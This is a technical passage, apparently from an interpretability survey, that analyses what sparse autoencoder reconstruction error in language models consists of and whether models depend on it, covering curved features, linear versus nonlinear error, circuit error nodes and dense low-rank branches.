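Engels and colleagues found that in middle layers, at a fixed L0, one part of the error stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows. Missing features also don't easily explain this, but curved features might.

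### Features that lie along curves

The days of the week form a cycle, and a model could represent them as points around a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as age, temperature, colour or day, and found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called feature manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does. But because the prompts isolated single concepts, the results don't show how much of the variance in activations on ordinary text comes from such shapes.

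An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents that together span its plane, or with many latents that each cover a short arc, which is called tiling. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The total loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, until it levelled off after dozens.

That could draw latents away from rare features. Suppose a curved feature appears on half of all tokens and its loss with n latents is n^−0.1. Going from 1,000 latents to 1,001 reduces the average loss by about 0.000025. Learning a simple feature of strength 1 that appears on fewer than one token in 40,000 would reduce it by less, so training would favour using the extra latent to tile the curved feature more finely.

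Michaud and colleagues work out the general case, in which every feature's loss falls as n^−β:

| Condition | Total loss falls as | Number of features found grows as |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | N^−α | N |
| β < α | N^−β | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

In the second case, the share of latents that represent a new feature tends towards zero as the SAE grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features.

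The model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature, that the latent's direction lies within that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are orthogonal. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions.

Their own experiments also give a reason to doubt that tiling is a serious problem. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same length, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in length between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes, with two latents for each axis, one per direction. Real features vary in strength, so the case with varying lengths may be more realistic.

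If SAEs used many latents to tile common curves, many latents would have a neighbour pointing in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours never fired. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way.

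Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often mix the two solutions, producing many redundant latents that respond to overlapping parts of a shape. They point out that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the shape is easy to find among the latents. An SAE can fragment a curve badly and still leave little error.

### How much error curvature leaves

Zaher and colleagues make the most direct case that curved features cause the shortfall. They distinguish a surface's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways to move along it, from its curvature. Tiling a surface with latents becomes much less efficient as its dimension rises. Halving the spacing between latents cuts the squared error to roughly a quarter if each point uses only its nearest latent, but this takes twice as many latents on a curve and about a million times as many on a 20-dimensional surface.

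They tested both properties on 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions, placed in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs used k = 32 and had between 256 and 4,096 latents. They reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with an error below 0.002%. Among curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell as the number of latents grew, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error that remained at 4,096 latents, dimension alone explained 23% of the variation and curvature alone explained 51%.

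In Gemma 2, dimension and curvature together predicted how quickly error fell at held-out layers better than smooth functions of layer depth did. Within each model, the fitted floors also ranked in the same order as dimension and curvature. But with only three layers per model, a match in both models would happen by chance one time in 36.

Their argument for a permanent floor is geometric. Any k latents span a flat space of at most k dimensions. A curved d-dimensional surface can bend into as many as d(d+1)/2 further directions, so k latents can't cover a patch of it fully if

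k < d + d(d+1)/2

At the six Gemma layers, d is between about 15 and 26, so the right-hand side is at least 135, well above k = 50.

This argument holds for a patch of fixed size, but a wider dictionary can use different latents on smaller patches. In the limit, it could have a latent for every point on the surface and reconstruct each point exactly with that one latent. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1. Curvature should therefore slow the decline in error without stopping it, though on a 20-dimensional surface the decline may be too slow to matter in practice. Zaher and colleagues say that the error at their largest width is not the limit for an infinitely wide dictionary.

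### Latents that fit curves

If the shapes are the problem, latents that can represent them directly should help. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that multiply two linear readings of the activation:

z = (l · x)(r · x)

The autoencoder reconstructs the products of every pair of entries in x, rather than x itself. For a two-dimensional activation, these are x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Every point on a circle of radius 1 satisfies x₁² + x₂² = 1, so a fixed sum of two bilinear latents describes the whole circle. An activation with 2,304 entries has about 2.7 million such products, but Dooms and Gauderis rewrite the squared error so that training doesn't have to compute them all.

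Their examples include an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year and a triangle for different senses of "new". Other examples, such as verb negation, looked like ordinary linear features.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) extended the method with composite latents, each a fixed weighted sum of a few squared readings. A composite latent can pick out an ellipsoid, for example. They report that multi-dimensional shapes are very common in language models and that composite latents lower the reconstruction error.

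That error is measured on the products, though, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary SAE's FVU. The products are also identical for x and −x, so the method can't distinguish an activation from its negative. These results support the view that curved features are common, but they don't show what share of an SAE's error comes from them.

### A curve that spans many dimensions

A curve can have one intrinsic dimension and still pass through hundreds of dimensions of the activation space. Suppose every activation contains a component of length 1 that depends on a single quantity t, which runs around a loop. Its coordinates are cos(jt) and sin(jt) for j from 1 to 100, all equally strong. The component fills 200 dimensions evenly, so the best 20 directions capture only 10% of it. An SAE that spaces latents evenly along the curve and uses one per token does no better with 20 latents, but it improves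 quickly as the number grows:

| Latents on the curve | Share of the component left as error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 200 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 0.3% |

With few latents, this component would look like a dense remainder that is neither sparse nor low-rank, but with 2,000 latents it would look sparse because each latent would fire on only 0.05% of tokens.

Robust PCA with a known dictionary would also classify the curved component as sparse if the dictionary included those 2,000 latents. For 10,000 tokens and λ = 0.03, the penalty would be about 1,414 for putting the component in the low-rank part and about 300 for putting it in the sparse part. The flat plane in the earlier example went to the low-rank part because its penalty there was 141, compared with the same 300 in the sparse part. Both components are present on every token, but the method would classify only the flat one as dense.

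## What the reconstruction error is made of, and whether the model needs it

Dense noise, rare features, curved features and poor fitting can all leave the same amount of reconstruction error, so we can't tell from the amount alone which is responsible. Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error by testing how much of it a linear regression could predict from the activation the SAE was reconstructing.

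They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a similar public collection called Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and ignored the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

### How predictable the error is

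Engels and colleagues report that one regression explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length from token to token. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the model's loss on the token, did much worse.

Another regression predicted the whole error vector, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 15% and 72%. The R² was lower for SAEs that were wider or had a higher L0. Engels and colleagues summarise this by saying that about half of the error is linearly predictable. But they averaged R² over coordinates, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this average can differ from the share of the total error that the regression explains. If one coordinate had 99% of the error and an R² of 0.9, and another had 1% and an R² of 0.1, the average would be 0.5, but the regression would explain 89% of the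 error.

SAEs of different sizes have high reconstruction error on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant gives a good prediction of a larger SAE's squared error on that token.

Engels and colleagues explain the first result by supposing that much of the error consists of sparse features the SAE hasn't learned. For example, the error might contain two features at right angles, A with strength 2 whenever it is present and B with strength 3. The squared length of the error is then 4 when only A is present, 9 when only B is, and 13 when both are. A linear regression can predict these values perfectly, because they equal twice the A component plus three times the B component.

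The squared length of Gaussian noise is uncorrelated with its direction, so if the error were Gaussian noise of constant strength, the regression would explain nothing. The regression explains 70% to 95%, which is good evidence that such noise isn't the main part of the error. This is weaker evidence for unlearned features, because noise that is stronger in some contexts than in others would also have a predictable length.

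A few unusual tokens could also produce a high R² for squared length. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounts for essentially all of the squared error, because those tokens have enormous activations. A regression could reach a high R² just by separating them from the rest. Engels and colleagues probably avoid the worst of this problem because they leave out the first 200 tokens of each text, and such tokens tend to come early.

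### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the second regression predicts linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. If an SAE has no latent for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others, the missing component is a fixed linear function of the activation, so the error is entirely linear. A threshold produces mostly nonlinear error. Suppose a feature's strength is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally often, and its latent outputs zero below 2.5 and the exact strength above it. The error is then 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0, and a linear regression on the strength explains only 3% of the error's variation.

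In the middle layers (layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model), the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, and only the linear error shrank. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fitted law as

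FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · M^(−0.317)

where M is the number of latents. This gives a total error of about 31% with 16,384 latents and 22% with a million. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in an SAE of the smaller size, so each would be roughly 15.5% of the variance. If the nonlinear part stays at 15.5%, the linear part falls to about 6.5% with a million latents and levels off at about 3%.

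### A model of the error

To interpret this, Engels and colleagues write each activation as

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

where the yᵢ are feature directions and the weights wᵢ are mostly zero. Dense(x), as before, is whatever no small subspace holds, which could include nonlinear features as well as Gaussian noise. They assume that the SAE learns the m most common features imperfectly and can't learn Dense(x) at all. The error then has three parts:

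error = Dense(x) + Introduced(x) + Σ wᵢyᵢ over the features not yet learned

Introduced(x) is the error the SAE makes on features it has learned, by getting their directions or strengths slightly wrong.

Engels and colleagues say robust PCA doesn't directly apply to learning an autoencoder. They say the dense-and-sparse model of Tasissa and colleagues exactly matches their own equation, but leave fitting it to language model activations for future work.

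They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of Dense(x) and unlearned features, and the nonlinear error mostly of Introduced(x). If so, the linear error of an actual SAE doesn't measure the dense part alone, because it also includes unlearned features. Separating the two requires extrapolating to an infinitely wide dictionary, where no unlearned features remain. The 3% above would then be the estimate of Dense(x) in that layer. That estimate is the small difference between a fitted floor and a level assumed to stay constant, so the true value could easily be zero or several times larger.

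The interpretation also depends on two assumptions. The first is that Introduced(x) has no linear component. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if it does, their method overestimates Dense(x). For example, Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and uniform shrinkage is linear. They found that the linear error is more than shrinkage, because its cosine similarity with the activation was about 0.5, whereas shrinkage alone would give a similarity near 1.

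The other assumption is that Dense(x) and the unlearned features lie in different directions from the learned features. This can't be strictly true of an SAE with 16,384 latents, because the learned directions almost certainly span the whole space. It could still be approximately true if the learned features have little strength along some directions.

### What linear predictability measures

Suppose we replace the SAE with PCA and keep only the strongest directions. If x is an activation with the mean subtracted, its reconstruction is Px, where P projects onto those directions, and the error is (I − P)x. This error is a linear function of x, so a linear regression predicts it perfectly, whether the activations consist of sparse features, Gaussian noise or points on a curve. An error can therefore be completely linear because of the method that produced it.

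Like PCA, an SAE can neglect weak directions, because reconstructing strong ones reduces its error more. Suppose 80% of the activations' variance lies along strong directions and 20% along weak ones, the SAE loses a fixed share of the variance in each group, and its error is uncorrelated with its reconstruction. In each direction, the share of the error that a regression explains then equals the share of the variance that the SAE lost.

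| Lost along strong directions | Lost along weak directions | FVU | Share of the error that is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 10% | 90% | 26% | 65% |
| 7.5% | 100% | 26% | 79% |
| 0% (PCA) | 100% | 20% | 100% |

In this simplified setting, linear predictability measures how unevenly the error is spread over directions. It would be the same whether the weak directions contained rare features, dense noise or curved features.

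It also means that an SAE's error can be mostly nonlinear even when the data are completely dense. If the activations are Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, and a TopK SAE reconstructs them with an FVU of 40%, only about 40% of its error is linear. PCA on the same data with the same FVU would leave error that is 100% linear, so the difference comes from the method.

For the layer 20 SAE with 16,384 latents, about half of the error was linear, compared with an FVU of about 31%. This suggests that the SAE misses some directions much more than others. Engels and colleagues likewise interpret their results as evidence of large linear subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn, but the comparison doesn't show what those subspaces contain.

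*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides direct evidence that the result depends on the SAE. It repeated the analysis on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on medical text, which explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their remaining error was less linearly predictable, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. The paper concludes that much of the linear error in general-purpose SAEs is structure that a dictionary could have learned. This supports the unlearned-features explanation, at least for medical text. But a narrow set of texts also has fewer features to learn, so we can't infer from this result how much dense structure would remain on ordinary text.

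### Two synthetic tests

Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial data in which they controlled each source of error. They used the reconstructions from a layer 20 SAE with 16,384 latents as activations. These vectors are exact sparse sums of known directions. They then removed some latents from the dictionary to imitate unlearned features, added Gaussian noise to the vectors to imitate Dense(x), and added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output to imitate Introduced(x).

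| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated Dense(x) | Correlation with estimated Introduced(x) |
|---|---|---|
| The activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method distinguished the two kinds of noise well. But a high correlation shows that the estimate rises with the noise, not that it gives the right amount. The artificial Introduced(x) was also independent of the activation, whereas real errors from thresholds and shrinkage depend on it. The test therefore assumed that introduced error isn't linear.

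The method failed on a different kind of artificial data, in which each vector was a sum of about 100 features drawn from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Engels and colleagues simulated an SAE by leaving out some of the features and adding no noise. The nonlinear error should have been zero however many features they left out, but it rose and then fell as they left out more.

A short calculation gives this shape. Random features overlap, so the missing features and the remaining ones are spread over the same directions. If the missing features account for a share q of the variance, the best linear prediction of the missing part is q times the activation. This leaves q(1 − q) of the variance unexplained, which is 9% when q is 10% or 90%, and 25% when q is 50%. The regression counts missing features as nonlinear error only because they overlap with the others.

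Engels and colleagues call the failure unsurprising, because random vectors are a poor substitute for activations. They cite *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), which found that even synthetic activations built from SAE latents don't behave like real ones. Real activations sit on a plateau where small changes barely affect the model's output, and the synthetic activations lacked this plateau. This is a fair reply, but the same objection applies to the test that worked, because that test used sums of SAE latents.

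The constant nonlinear error is a reason to think the successful test is closer to real activations. The total error at layer 20 falls by about 9 percentage points between 16,384 and a million latents. If the newly learned features had overlapped with the others as random vectors do, most of that fall would have been in the nonlinear part, but that part stayed constant.

This argument doesn't extend to dense noise. Suppose noise makes up 10% of the variance in every direction. The regression can predict only a tenth of that noise, so the other nine tenths count as nonlinear error, however wide the dictionary becomes. We would therefore expect a constant nonlinear error both from introduced error and from dense noise spread over the same directions as the features.

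### Are the two parts different in kind?

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the layer 20 SAE's error, for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. They take this as evidence that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

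The difference is small, and both SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained. Because the linear error is a linear transformation of the whole activation, it can also contain weakened copies of features the original SAE had already learned, not just features it missed. If the SAE lost the same share in every direction, the linear error would be a smaller copy of the activation, and a new SAE trained on it would find the same interpretable latents again. Comparing the new latents with the old ones would show how much of the difference comes from such copies.

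If the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, we might expect a better encoder to reduce it. But when Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, the iterative method mentioned earlier, using the same number of latents per token, the total FVU fell by only 3 to 5% and the nonlinear part hardly changed. They suspect that gradient pursuit mainly fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

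So the one-pass encoder is probably not the main source of error in these SAEs. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. However, slightly wrong learned directions or too low an L0 would also introduce error, and no encoder could remove it. Gradient pursuit also isn't guaranteed to find the best code, and the dictionaries had been trained to work with the original encoders.

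Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted half of the nonlinear error at layer 20. They warn that this may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction. The outputs of SAEs on the components feeding into the layer (the previous layer's residual stream and the attention and feedforward outputs) predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

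### What happens when the error is missing

We can test whether the model uses the error without knowing what the error contains. The usual test is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the cross-entropy loss increases. This loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token. By this measure, the error matters a great deal in large models. Gao and colleagues found that inserting a TopK SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, as Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) note in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*.

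"Loss recovered" can hide the damage an SAE does, because it compares the SAE with deleting the activation altogether. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, inserting the SAE raises it to 2.3, and replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 12. The SAE then recovers 97% of the loss, even though an increase of 0.3 is large for a language model. Replacing the activation with its average usually raises the loss less than replacing it with zeros, so using the average as the baseline would give the same SAE a lower score.

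Engels and colleagues tested which part of the error matters by adding either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear part. So the nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. But restoring any part of the error brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, so the experiment doesn't show that either part contains features the model uses.

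The direction of the error can matter as much as its size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) splits the error into a part along the gradient of the model's prediction and a part perpendicular to it. In some cases, the model's loss was lower with the ScopeSAE reconstruction than with the original activation, which the paper attributes to the SAE removing the perpendicular part. Some of what an SAE leaves out may therefore not help predict the next token, though it could still help predict later tokens.

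### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological. If they were a random loss of detail, they should have changed the predictions no more than the random moves did.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that this comparison used the wrong kind of random change. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If half of the variation lay in 10 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a uniformly random change would have, on average, only 1.3% of its squared length in those 10. Most of the change would be in directions where activations vary little,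 and the model may be less sensitive to those.

Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier tried to improve the baseline by moving the activation towards another activation, either real or randomly generated with the same mean and covariance. Lee and Heimersheim point out that this is also flawed, because moving 30% of the way from x to another activation t gives 0.7x + 0.3t, which weakens everything that x represented as well as adding something new. They instead moved x along the difference between two other activations, using both real activations and random ones with the same covariance.

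They compared the baselines on about two million tokens using KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The SAE errors still altered the predictions far more than uniformly random changes did, but the new baselines generally altered them about as much as the SAE errors. At layer 6, the match was close for SAEs with a range of L0 values. At other layers it varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

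This largely removes the reason for calling the errors pathological, but they still damage the model about as much as typical differences of the same size between activations. The results also count against the version of the dense explanation in which SAE errors in GPT-2 small are mostly Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, since such errors should have resembled the uniformly random changes. They don't rule out noise that follows the covariance of the activations, because random changes of that kind had almost the same effect as differences between real activations.

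### Large errors can be harmless

Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. When they moved activations along the error direction, the effect stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82. An SAE can therefore miss a large part of the activation without changing the predictions much, if its training puts the error in directions to which the model is less sensitive.

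An SAE can achieve a low reconstruction error by using many latents for something that hardly affects the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an extreme example from the work that introduced end-to-end SAEs. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, while an end-to-end SAE had two. Replacing the component along that direction with its value from another text barely changed the model's output, except at the first token.

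Very strong directions can also hide error in other directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs reconstruct the first principal component almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error along it. If that component accounts for 60% of the variance, an overall FVU of 20% means the SAE leaves half of the remaining variance unexplained.

Comparisons between SAEs confirm that reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict how much an SAE damages the model. The SAEs in *ReSAE* explain less variance than ordinary SAEs, but they did less damage at every sparsity level when their reconstructions replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, each computed from the original activation. With these SAEs at k = 320, the model's loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

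*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of changing single latents predicted the effect of changing several at once. It compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B on three behaviours, including copying and subject-verb agreement. FVU had almost no correlation with errors in predicting the direction of the combined effect (between −0.11 and −0.01). A measure based on how well the separate effects add up had a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.43 with those errors. An SAE with better reconstruction therefore needn't be more useful for predicting what the model will do.

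### Error terms in circuits

Researchers also use SAEs to trace circuits, which are small sets of latents that produce a particular behaviour. Because the latents don't account for the whole activation, Marks and colleagues (2024) included the reconstruction error as a node in the circuit. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

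However, the error nodes also contributed to the model's behavior. *RelP* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different method for scoring nodes and confirmed that removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupts the model. Removing the error nodes for attention and feedforward outputs had a smaller effect, which is unsurprising because each of those outputs is only one addition to the residual stream, while the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have passed on. The result shows that the model depends on something in the error, but it doesn't show whether the part it depends on is dense.

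Keeping the error in the circuit can make a latent seem less important than it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserted a Gemma Scope SAE after every layer of Gemma 2 2B, computed each error on the original prompt, and held it fixed while switching latents off. This guarantees that the model behaves normally until a latent is changed. But on the paper's prompts the FVU ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22, so at some layers more than half of the variance stayed fixed. If the error contains a second copy of the information in a latent, switching off the latent won't remove that information.

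*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, uses cross-layer transcoders and adds error nodes to make up for what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Two scores, both defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much the explanation relies on these nodes. Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or token embeddings instead of errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from input to output that avoid error nodes.

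*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the scores for an 18-layer model with 10 million transcoder features:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

Even with the better method, 39% of the influence passes through at least one error node. A path counts as unexplained if any step on it is an error, so this doesn't mean that the transcoder fails to explain 39% of the activations. The survey suggests that the better replacement score may be due to shorter paths, which have fewer steps where an error can occur. A rough calculation supports this. If each step avoids errors with a probability equal to the completeness score, a path of 3.7 steps avoids them with probability 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40, and a path of 2.3 steps with probability 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. These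 are close to the actual scores, so the error at each step may have hardly changed.

A behaviour can have a small circuit without error nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through individual feedforward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons are part of the model itself, so they leave no reconstruction error. With a better method for scoring importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. However, single neurons may be harder to interpret, and the method doesn't break down the residual stream.

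### Adapting the model to the SAE

If the error contained information that the model needs and that is nowhere else, only a better SAE could repair the damage. Chen, Engels and Tegmark tested whether changing the model could help instead. They inserted a trained SAE, froze it, and fine-tuned the model around it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a small trainable correction:

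output = Wx + ABx

A and B are narrow matrices, so their product has low rank. This product is a change to the model's weights, not a component of its activations. Training adjusted A and B to make the model's predictions with the SAE match the original model's predictions without it.

With Gemma Scope SAEs, training the adapters on 15 million tokens removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss). The adapters were still improving when training ended, so longer training might have removed more. In one experiment, adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE achieved 88% of the gain from adapting all the later layers.

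In these experiments, Chen and colleagues changed only layers after the SAE. Those layers receive nothing but the reconstruction, so the adapters couldn't recover information missing from it. At least some of the original damage must therefore have come from the form of the reconstruction. Either the later layers, which were trained on ordinary activations, processed the altered ones badly, or they didn't use information in the reconstruction that helps predict what was missing. Engels and colleagues' finding that the reconstruction predicts half of the nonlinear error fits the second possibility.

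The gains were larger when several SAEs were in place at once. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78, and with three it fell from 3.55 to 2.45. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the single-SAE results, because here the adapters also changed layers before some of the SAEs. Those layers could have learned to produce activations that the SAEs reconstruct more accurately.

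Despite the overall improvement, the loss became worse on 37% of tokens. The improvement also doesn't show that the original model can do without the error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes the model, whereas interpretability research usually aims to explain a fixed one. The remaining 45% to 70% of the damage could come from information, dense or sparse, that the SAE had permanently lost, or from adapters that were too small or trained too little.

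## What happens when an SAE is given a dense branch

Researchers can also add a low-rank component to the autoencoder instead of the model. Deng and colleagues placed a small linear branch beside an SAE so that the branch, rather than the sparse dictionary, could represent dense, low-rank content. Among published experiments, this comes closest to splitting a language model's activations into a sparse part and a low-rank part.

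### A branch with 24 dimensions

The branch compresses each activation to r numbers and then expands them back to full width. With V as the compressing matrix and U as the expanding one, the whole autoencoder computes

x̂ = UVx + Df + c

where f, D and c are the latents, dictionary and offset of an ordinary SAE. Nothing makes the r numbers sparse, so the branch can be active on every token, but it can write only to r fixed directions. At r = 2,304, it could copy every Gemma 2 2B activation exactly and leave the SAE nothing to do. The choice of r therefore limits what can count as dense, much as the penalty λ does in robust PCA. (Tasissa and colleagues' DenSaE has a similar structure, but they trained it on images.)

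Deng and colleagues added a dense branch with r = 24 to a Matryoshka SAE and a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. The branch reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At matched sparsity, it also improved both SAEs' results on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can classify text. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one concept disrupts a classifier for that concept without affecting the others.

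If dense latents mostly code a small subspace, as the retraining experiment at layer 25 suggested, an SAE with a dense branch should have fewer of them. But the sparsity penalty doesn't apply to the branch, so the branch will learn whichever 24 directions reduce the error most. In the earlier example, one latent merged 30 rare features of computer code and fired on 19% of tokens. A branch could make that latent unnecessary too, even though all 30 features are sparse.

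### Does the sparsity really match?

If "matched sparsity" means equal L0, the comparison doesn't count the branch's 24 numbers. At an L0 of 80, the plain SAE describes each token with 80 numbers, while the SAE with a branch uses 104. If the plain SAE uses about 24 latents per token on the same 24 directions, it has 56 left for everything else. The SAE with a branch has all 80, which is 43% more.

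A larger budget could improve probing by itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, in this layer, small sets of latents classified text best at an L0 of around 200. A fairer comparison would use a plain SAE with an L0 of 104, or put the branch beside an SAE with an L0 of 56.

However, counting each branch dimension as a full latent may be too strict. Describing a sparse code means recording which latents fired as well as their values, and identifying 80 active latents out of 16,384 takes about 9 bits per active latent. The branch always uses the same directions, so only its values need to be recorded. It also adds only about 110,000 parameters, compared with 75 million in an SAE of that size.

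An SAE without a dense branch can form a similar dense component from its own latents if k, the number of latents active per token, is large enough. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that SAEs on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, began to learn many dense latents at around k = 256, and especially at k = 512. With so many latents active at once, using the same directions on every token becomes a competitive way to reduce error, as it is in PCA. The latents were noticeably less interpretable in that range. A branch may therefore help more by keeping dense latents out of the dictionary than by representing something new.

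### Removing what the branch absorbed

Deng and colleagues tested whether the model needs the absorbed component, which they call a "computational scaffold". Removing it multiplied next-token cross-entropy by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, multiplied it by only 2.8.

A 7.5-fold increase in loss is too large to come only from missing information. For the same model and layer, Neuronpedia lists a cross-entropy of 2.94 normally and 12.44 after deleting the entire activation. The second number is almost exactly what the model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary of about 256,000 the same probability. If the normal loss in Deng and colleagues' experiment was also near 2.94, removing the scaffold raised it to about 22, far worse than uniform guessing. A loss that high means the model confidently predicts the wrong tokens, so the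 later layers must be processing the altered activation badly.

Normalisation could contribute to this. If the scaffold makes up 80% of an activation's squared length, removing it leaves 45% of the length. The next normalisation step then scales up the remainder by a factor of 2.2.

Removing almost the same subspace with PCA does much less damage, possibly because the two subspaces differ in one direction that matters. Two 24-dimensional subspaces that share 23 directions and are perpendicular in the last still have an average overlap of 96%.

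The two removals may also be different operations. PCA deletes an activation's component along each direction, but a branch can read along one direction and write along another. Suppose a one-dimensional branch reads the sum of both coordinates and writes along (1, 0). For the activation (3, 4), its output is (7, 0). Deleting the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), but subtracting the branch's output leaves (−4, 4), which makes the first coordinate negative instead of zero. The full autoencoder could still be accurate, because the sparse part can learn to make up the difference.

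The average activation is another possible cause. PCA usually describes variation around the average. If a coordinate has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, replacing it with its average typically changes it by about 5, while setting it to zero changes it by about 50. Deleting the average can therefore do much more damage than keeping it, even though both operations remove the same information about the text. Removing both subspaces in the same way, keeping the average, would show how much of the gap comes from the directions themselves.

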